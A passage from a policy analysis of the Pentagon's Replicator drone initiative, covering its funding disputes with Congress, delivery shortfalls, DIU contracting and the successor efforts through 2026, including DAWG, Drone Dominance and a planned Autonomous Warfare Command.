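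Hicks later assured Gallagher that the Pentagon had never considered such a trade. According to Hicks and Sherman, the money came from less important accounts where spending was behind schedule. They do not name the accounts, so outsiders cannot check this. The House hearing took place before the Pentagon asked to move any money, so it was a warning, not evidence that such a trade took place.

### Following the money

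In July 2023, a month before Replicator's launch, Senate appropriators refused to give the Pentagon "blanket authority" to start new programmes outside the yearly budget. Their report on the defence spending bill noted that Congress usually approved such requests, and said the Pentagon was not making full use of the powers it had. Hicks told the Defense Writers Group (2023) that she took the message from Congress as "Do what you can with what you have".

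Three figures appear in most accounts of what followed.

| Figure | What it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | A February 2024 request to reprogram fiscal year 2023 money | Appropriators used the proposed sources to fund Replicator in the 2024 spending law |
| More than $200 million | The amount for Replicator that Congress acknowledged in the fiscal year 2024 spending law | Congress passed the law in March 2024, almost six months late |
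| $500 million | The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2025 | Congress passed no regular defence spending law that year; a separate law provided $500 million for similar systems in July 2025 |

Fiscal-year labels are confusing because they can refer to the year Congress first provided money or the year officials moved it. Procurement money usually stays available for three years, so in February 2024, five months into fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon could still ask to move money from fiscal year 2023.

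The request was large enough to need consent from the leaders of all four armed services and appropriations committees. Haley and colleagues give the fiscal year 2024 limit for purchasing accounts as $15 million or 20 percent of a budget line, whichever was less. On a $40 million line, for example, the Pentagon would have needed permission to move more than $8 million.

Sources disagree about what Congress did next. Haley and colleagues write that it approved the reprogramming. Hicks and Sherman say that appropriators, without waiting for all four committees to review the request, cancelled the money in the accounts the Pentagon had offered and provided it again for Replicator in the 2024 spending law. Their version is more detailed, and Hicks was in charge at the time. If they are right, the Senate Armed Services Committee lost its chance to approve or refuse the transfer as a committee,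 although its members could still vote on the whole spending law.

The Congressional Research Service lists the $200 million as additional to the $300 million request, which would bring the total to $500 million. But if the 2024 law included money from that request, this total counts some of it twice. Hicks and Sherman say the law actually provided more than the public figure. The Pentagon and Congress agreed to keep the budget lines secret because their names would have shown what kinds of drones the Pentagon was buying first.

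Replicator's first year probably cost about $500 million, as Hicks's team had estimated. In April 2025, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million so far. He wanted to raise spending to $5 billion a year.

In the second year, a stopgap law largely held Pentagon funding at the previous year's amounts and in the same budget lines. It is unclear how much of the $500 million request the Pentagon could spend under that law. The July 2025 law, which came less than two months before Replicator's deadline, included $500 million to prevent "delays in delivery of attritable autonomous military capabilities". Hicks and Sherman think this money was meant to match the request.

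### Speed and control of spending

The dispute over flexible money goes beyond Replicator. The normal budget process takes about two years, so officials have to decide what to buy before they know which designs will work. Suppose Congress provides $100 million for drone boats, and six months later the boats are failing their tests while a new aerial drone is ready for production. If the money were flexible, the Pentagon could move it to the aerial drone within weeks instead of having to ask permission or wait for the next budget.

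But Congress approved boats in this example. If officials can buy something else without asking Congress, it has less control over how the military develops, and it is harder to hold anyone responsible for the failed boats. The Constitution gives Congress the power to decide how the government spends money, and Senate appropriators cited that power in their 2023 report.

House appropriators were more willing to take the risk and proposed a $1 billion fund for DIU to manage. The final 2024 law gave DIU $983 million for all its work. Part of DIU's budget is "colorless", which means DIU can spend it on research, purchases or maintenance. In return, DIU promised to tell appropriators how it used the money.

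Hicks has a good argument that Congress caused some of the delay. Replicator's plan assumed that Congress would pass its spending laws on time, and Congress did not. Giving officials limited freedom to move money between similar systems, with prompt notice to the committees, would help when a design fails, but not much when Congress has not passed a budget.

### What Congress and the public could judge

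Pentagon officials gave nearly 40 briefings in Congress on Replicator between October 2023 and August 2024, according to Hicks, who said the initiative used 0.059 percent of the defence budget. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon No. 2 Hicks defends her Replicator drone initiative after Hill scrutiny* (2024) reports that she called for Congress to show more trust, because it could not examine everything the Pentagon did so closely. Her percentage is consistent with spending $500 million from a budget of about $850 billion. The "about 0.5 percent" in Hicks and Sherman's history appears to be a mistake, since it would mean more than $4 billion a year.

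Her complaint has some merit, but Replicator is more important than its small budget suggests. Hicks wanted it to change how the whole Pentagon buys weapons, so Congress has good reason to look closely at the first attempt.

Members with access to classified information learned much more than the public. In February 2024, the Pentagon sent Congress a classified plan for spending on the first group of systems. Appropriators then funded it and kept asking for detailed updates. According to Haley and colleagues, Senate appropriators also wanted Hicks and Grady to explain how the services would adopt each system the Pentagon announced. The total of nearly 40 briefings does not show how many went to the Senate Armed Services Committee or its emerging threats subcommittee, or what members learned from them.

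The public knew Replicator's goal, deadline and approximate cost and, from May 2024, the names of a few systems, but this was not enough to judge whether the drones were cheap. If $1 billion bought 2,000 systems, the average price would be $500,000; for 8,000, it would be $125,000. Even an accurate average would combine small aerial drones with boats and software. The full cost may be higher than $1 billion because the services also have to pay for maintenance, and Hicks told them and other sponsors to find their own money for most of the second group of systems.

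The classified spending plan should have let some members judge the cost of the first group of drones. Their value is harder to judge because it depends on whether they would make a difference in a war over Taiwan. Clark testified that the Pentagon had not done strong analysis before choosing its approach. The appropriators' decision to fund the plan shows that they found it acceptable, but not whether anyone had answered Clark's criticism in private.

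The Congressional Research Service still listed the adequacy of information as an issue for Congress in January 2026, months after the deadline. Its other issues were:

- the total cost and which programmes would lose money;
- whether the chosen systems suit the long distances and bad weather of the Pacific;
- the risk of technical problems, delays and higher costs;
- whether Replicator follows the directive, the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and US international commitments;
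- how many people the services need to operate thousands of drones, and how to train them.

It suggested that Congress could require reports on Replicator by law or ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review it. Auditors could examine the classified prices and test results and publish conclusions that did not reveal them. That would give the public an independent judgment of the programme without telling China which drones to prepare for.

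## What Replicator delivered and what came after it

Replicator's 24 months ended in August 2025. Hicks had promised to field "multiple thousands" of drones by then, but the Pentagon would not say how many it had fielded. The best public figure comes from T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator 1, the initiative's first phase, at DIU until earlier that summer. At a Brookings Institution event, Allen said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones" to troops since late 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. He suggested that thousands more were on contract and still in production.

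### What the counts measured

The Congressional Research Service also gives a figure of hundreds, which it attributes to one former defence official. It cites a Brookings event, so this is probably Allen's figure again rather than a separate count. Haley and colleagues quote a DIU official as saying that "hundreds" of Switchblades, one type of Replicator drone, had arrived. They also write that DIU reported being on track in August 2025 to deliver the planned quantity. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the quantity is classified.

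Some of the disagreement is about whether to count drones when the Pentagon orders them, when it delivers them to units, or when they are ready for trained troops to use in a war. The directive's definition of fielding would exclude drones still in the factory. Allen counted drones supplied to troops, which comes closer to fielding, but a unit can receive drones before it has the training or spare parts to use them.

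Allen's count also stopped when he left, before the deadline. Manufacturers would have had to deliver well over a thousand more drones by then to reach the goal. On the public evidence, Replicator missed its target, probably by a wide margin, though many of the remaining drones may have arrived later.

Sarah Pearson of DIU called Replicator a "prototype effort" that the unit was handing over to the military services. A prototype effort was a much lower standard than the original goal. Another official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was ensuring the "successful transition" of proven systems, but would not discuss their cost or status.

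### What the Pentagon bought

The Pentagon named only some of the systems.

| System | Type | Main service to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (AeroVironment) | Loitering munition | Army |
| Altius-600 (Anduril) | Loitering munition | Marine Corps |
| Ghost-X (Anduril) and C-100 (Performance Drone Works) | Small aerial drones | Army |
| PRIME vessels | Drone boats | Navy |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Uncrewed aircraft | Air Force |

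The Pentagon also hired seven companies to write software for controlling the drones and helping them work together. It reportedly chose two more systems, Anduril's Dive-LD undersea drone and Fortem's DroneHunter F700, which intercepts other drones.

Several of these products were already on the market. AeroVironment introduced the Switchblade 600 in 2020, and the Army was using it before Replicator bought any. Ghost-X and the C-100 were on a list of drones cleared for Pentagon use. Choosing mature designs lowered the risk of technical failure, but it also makes Replicator look faster than it was. Scharre's average of 11 years for a major programme includes developing the weapon, while for much of its list Replicator mainly had to get companies to make more of something they already sold.

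It is unclear whether these were the right weapons for a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of Replicator in July 2024, which the Congressional Research Service links to the doubts about range and weather in the Pacific. The Service still described the review as ongoing in January 2026, five months after Replicator's deadline. By then, the Pentagon had given parts of Replicator's work to other organizations.

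### Did the Pentagon learn to buy faster?

Haley and colleagues make the most detailed independent case for Replicator, based on 29 interviews. They were not completely detached from the subject, since one of the three had worked at DIU the summer before. They credit Replicator with advancing drones that the services had neglected in favour of ships, fighter jets and long-range missiles. One former official told them that it "turned those autonomy orphans into winners".

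DIU's contracting process explains some of the speed. The unit publishes a short description of a problem and accepts proposals of up to five pages or fifteen slides for about ten days. The best bidders then pitch in person, and DIU negotiates contracts over the next two to three months. To avoid the slow process for approving military requirements, DIU started buying the drones, then asked the Joint Staff to find requirements it had already approved that matched them.

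This process has limits. In fiscal year 2023, DIU had so many projects that contracts took more than six months on average. The process also works best for products that companies already sell, so it would not help much with a new fighter jet.

Buying quickly also left the services less time to train operators, write tactics and plan maintenance. Many officials learned of Replicator when Hicks announced it, and resistance grew when the services realized they would have to pay for much of it. Security rules and limited bandwidth prevented remote software updates, so company technicians had to update the drones in person, which would be difficult if the drones were spread across islands in the western Pacific. The military had built most of its test ranges for crewed aircraft, and they had limited room for testing swarms or jamming.

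The study's own evidence also weakens the claim that others can repeat the process. Several people interviewed stressed Hicks's personal role in setting the requirement, finding the money and contracting with companies. The study concludes that buying at this speed would have been difficult or even impossible without her attention, and she left office in January 2025. Replicator proved less than Hicks intended. It showed that a determined deputy secretary can get contracts signed quickly, but not that the Pentagon can do this routinely or that the services can absorb the drones as fast as DIU can buy them.

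### Who took over the work

In February 2025, six months before the deadline, the Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing for Steve Feinberg, Trump's nominee to succeed Hicks. Feinberg wrote to the committee that he would "review the value of initiatives like Replicator", according to MeriTalk. He told senators that the military needed autonomous systems "in significant numbers" with a centralized "brain". He also supported buying urgent equipment quickly but did not explicitly endorse Replicator. Many Democrats focused on the Pentagon's layoffs and the firing of senior officers.

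After Feinberg took office, responsibility for the work changed several times.

| Date | Change | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Hegseth moves Replicator 2 to Joint Interagency Task Force 401 | The task force's director, under the deputy secretary |
| By March 2026 | DAWG leads on larger attack drones and small drone boats | Major General Steven Marks |
| July 2026 | The Pentagon puts all its uncrewed systems under one portfolio manager | The manager, who reports directly to the deputy secretary |
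| September 2026 | Hegseth announces an Autonomous Warfare Command | A future four-star commander |

Replicator 2 was a separate effort to protect bases and troops from small drones. The Pentagon announced it in September 2024 and, unlike with Replicator 1, planned to start the 24-month timeline only when Congress provided the money. The task force announced the first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

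The July change was the broadest. Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) reproduces the Pentagon's announcement, which gave the manager authority to direct the services' uncrewed programmes and their funding, as well as DIU, DAWG and the task force. Hicks had needed a steering group to persuade the services to cooperate, but the new manager has formal authority over them, so Congress has one official to question when a programme runs late.

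### What senators learned in March 2026

The full Senate Armed Services Committee questioned DAWG's director at a hearing on small drones on March 5, 2026. Marks appeared with Owen West and Travis Metz, who ran Drone Dominance, a separate programme to buy very small attack drones. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, said Drone Dominance would buy drones weighing less than 20 pounds and DAWG would handle larger one-way attack drones and small boats.

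Metz gave senators the kind of figures that Replicator had kept secret. He said the programme would spend $1.1 billion over 18 months (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). It had just invited 25 companies to a two-week competition at Fort Benning, where troops flew the drones against realistic targets and scored them. The winners would share orders for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, about $150 million in total, and deliver them within five months. Three more rounds would follow, with larger orders, harder tests and lower prices. The goal was to pay less than $2,000 per drone by the end.

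Even that price is high by Ukrainian standards. Metz estimated that Ukraine had built about 4.5 million drones in 2025 and that small ones cost from about $500 to the low thousands of dollars. Two Democrats who had recently visited Ukraine, Jeanne Shaheen and Richard Blumenthal, thought the Pentagon was moving too slowly. Shaheen said Ukrainians were updating their drones every two weeks, while the Pentagon planned a competition every six months. Metz replied that companies could update the software nightly or weekly between competitions.

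Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether the drones would be useful in the Pacific. Metz acknowledged that the distances there made many of them unsuitable for many missions. Drone Dominance may therefore deliver far more drones than Replicator but do little to offset China's advantage in numbers near Taiwan, which Replicator was meant to address. DAWG's larger, longer-range systems are more relevant to that problem, but Marks would discuss them only in a classified setting. He gave the same answer when Angus King, an independent from Maine, asked about undersea drones.

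Marks (2026) told the committee in his written testimony, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, that DAWG's "model works" and that it had shortened development times. He gave no quantities, prices or deadlines to support this and did not mention Replicator.

Senators also asked how the programmes fitted together. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, said he read about a new drone effort "every week or so" and asked how the Pentagon avoided duplication. Marks answered that DAWG included people from all the services and worked directly with commands in the field. But his testimony left the division of work unclear. He told one senator that DAWG focused on offence and left defence against drones to Task Force 401, and later told King that defence was part of DAWG's mission.

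Mark Kelly asked about LUCAS, a one-way attack drone based on Iran's Shahed 136. US forces had first used it in combat a few days earlier, in the war with Iran. Kelly wanted to know whether AI was helping to choose targets, who had checked the system and what control people had when a drone selected a target. Marks offered a classified briefing. When Kelly asked more broadly whether a person must make the final decision to strike, Marks said any system had to comply with the law of armed conflict. He did not say whether LUCAS counted as autonomous under the directive or had gone through the senior review. Kelly thought the law of armed conflict had not dealt with the issue and said Congress should write its own rules. He introduced his bill three months later.

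### The $55 billion request

DAWG had $225 million in fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon asked for about $55 billion for 2027. Ernst gave both figures at her subcommittee's May 2026 hearing, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The request is about 244 times as large as the 2026 budget and 55 times what the Pentagon planned to spend on Replicator over two years. The first comparison may exaggerate the growth, because DAWG was also spending money from the July 2025 reconciliation law.

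Reconciliation lets the Senate majority pass spending without minority votes. The administration wanted to get $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defence budget through reconciliation, as one-time "mandatory" money outside the yearly appropriations law. A large part of DAWG's request appears to have been in that package, since Senate appropriators later described their own funding for DAWG as a way to move more of the drone work into the regular budget.

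Rainey (2026) reported in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* that by late October there were serious doubts that Republicans could unite to pass the package before the current Congress ended. Defence officials were working on a smaller total of about $1.1 trillion.

The Senate appropriators' draft bill in November had nearly the same total. It included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Of this, $3 billion was additional money for DAWG and $2 billion was for Task Force 401. The $3 billion would be about 13 times DAWG's 2026 budget but only about 5 percent of the request, and the full $6.2 billion would cover a ninth of the request. The appropriators spread the money across the military services, so DAWG may have to work through them to spend it.

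The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to how the Pentagon wanted to pay for its weapons, but not to drones themselves. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argued that companies will not invest in factories without steady orders. One-time money also does not continue under a stopgap funding law, and almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it.

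Drone Dominance shows both sides of this argument. Reconciliation money got the programme started quickly, and its witnesses thanked the committee for it. But Metz expected troops to use up most of the drones in training within months, and said proper training would take hundreds of thousands of drones a year. Buying 200,000 a year at $2,000 each would cost $400 million annually, and one-time money is poorly suited to a recurring expense of that size.

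The full request is also doubtful on practical grounds, because DAWG had a $225 million budget and would need many more contracting officers, testers and engineers to spend $55 billion well. The appropriators' smaller increase would give DAWG time to hire them and give Congress some results to examine before it decided on more.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous and robotic systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities" and would both buy equipment and use it in operations. Hegseth set a target date of October 1, 2027, but the Pentagon still needs Congress to pass legislation. An interim team called Project Agincourt will test the idea. Its leaders are West, by then also the director of DIU, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy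 SEAL.

The Senate committee's 2027 defence policy bill, which it approved more than three months before Hegseth's speech, also provides for such a command. Accounts disagree on whether the bill would require the Pentagon to create one or only permit it. A requirement would prevent a later defence secretary from dropping the plan without going back to Congress, while permission would give Hegseth the legal basis he wants and leave the final decision with the Pentagon.

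In either case, the Senate has more influence over the command than it had over Replicator, which Hicks could launch without a new law. The command needs legislation, and its four-star commander will need Senate confirmation. Senators could use both to ask for delivery figures or a clear rule on who decides that a weapon is ready. That rule will matter more if buyers and users share a commander. Sharing one should help engineers fix problems quickly, but it would also give the people who want a drone in the field a large say in whether it is good enough. The main outside checks would be the directive's senior review and the Pentagon's testing office.

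### Do the complaints about Replicator still apply?

The complaint about secrecy no longer applies to Drone Dominance, which published its quantities and prices in advance, but it applies more strongly to DAWG than it did to Replicator. Replicator had a public goal and deadline, so Congress could see that it had missed them. Marks gave senators neither a goal nor a deadline, even though DAWG was about to ask for far more money. Disclosing a total number of drones and a delivery date would reveal little about the designs or tactics.

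Gallagher's fear that drones would take money from missiles seems less justified now. The Senate appropriators' bill has $47.2 billion for additional munitions and faster production, more than seven times the amount for drones and counter-drone systems. The bigger risk is that DAWG plans for one-time money that never arrives. Replicator also depended on funds that Congress had not yet approved, but it needed about $500 million a year, and a shortfall in DAWG's budget could be a hundred times that.

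The handover to the services is still a weak point. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, raised it in March, and West said the Pentagon was still working out how to make sure the services could absorb and maintain the drones. The new portfolio manager should be able to settle disputes between the services, but the Autonomous Warfare Command could take over much of the work only 15 months after the manager's post began. Each reorganization makes it harder to hold anyone to an earlier promise. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring whoever is in charge to report the same figures every year, including the number of drones ordered, delivered and held by units trained to use them.
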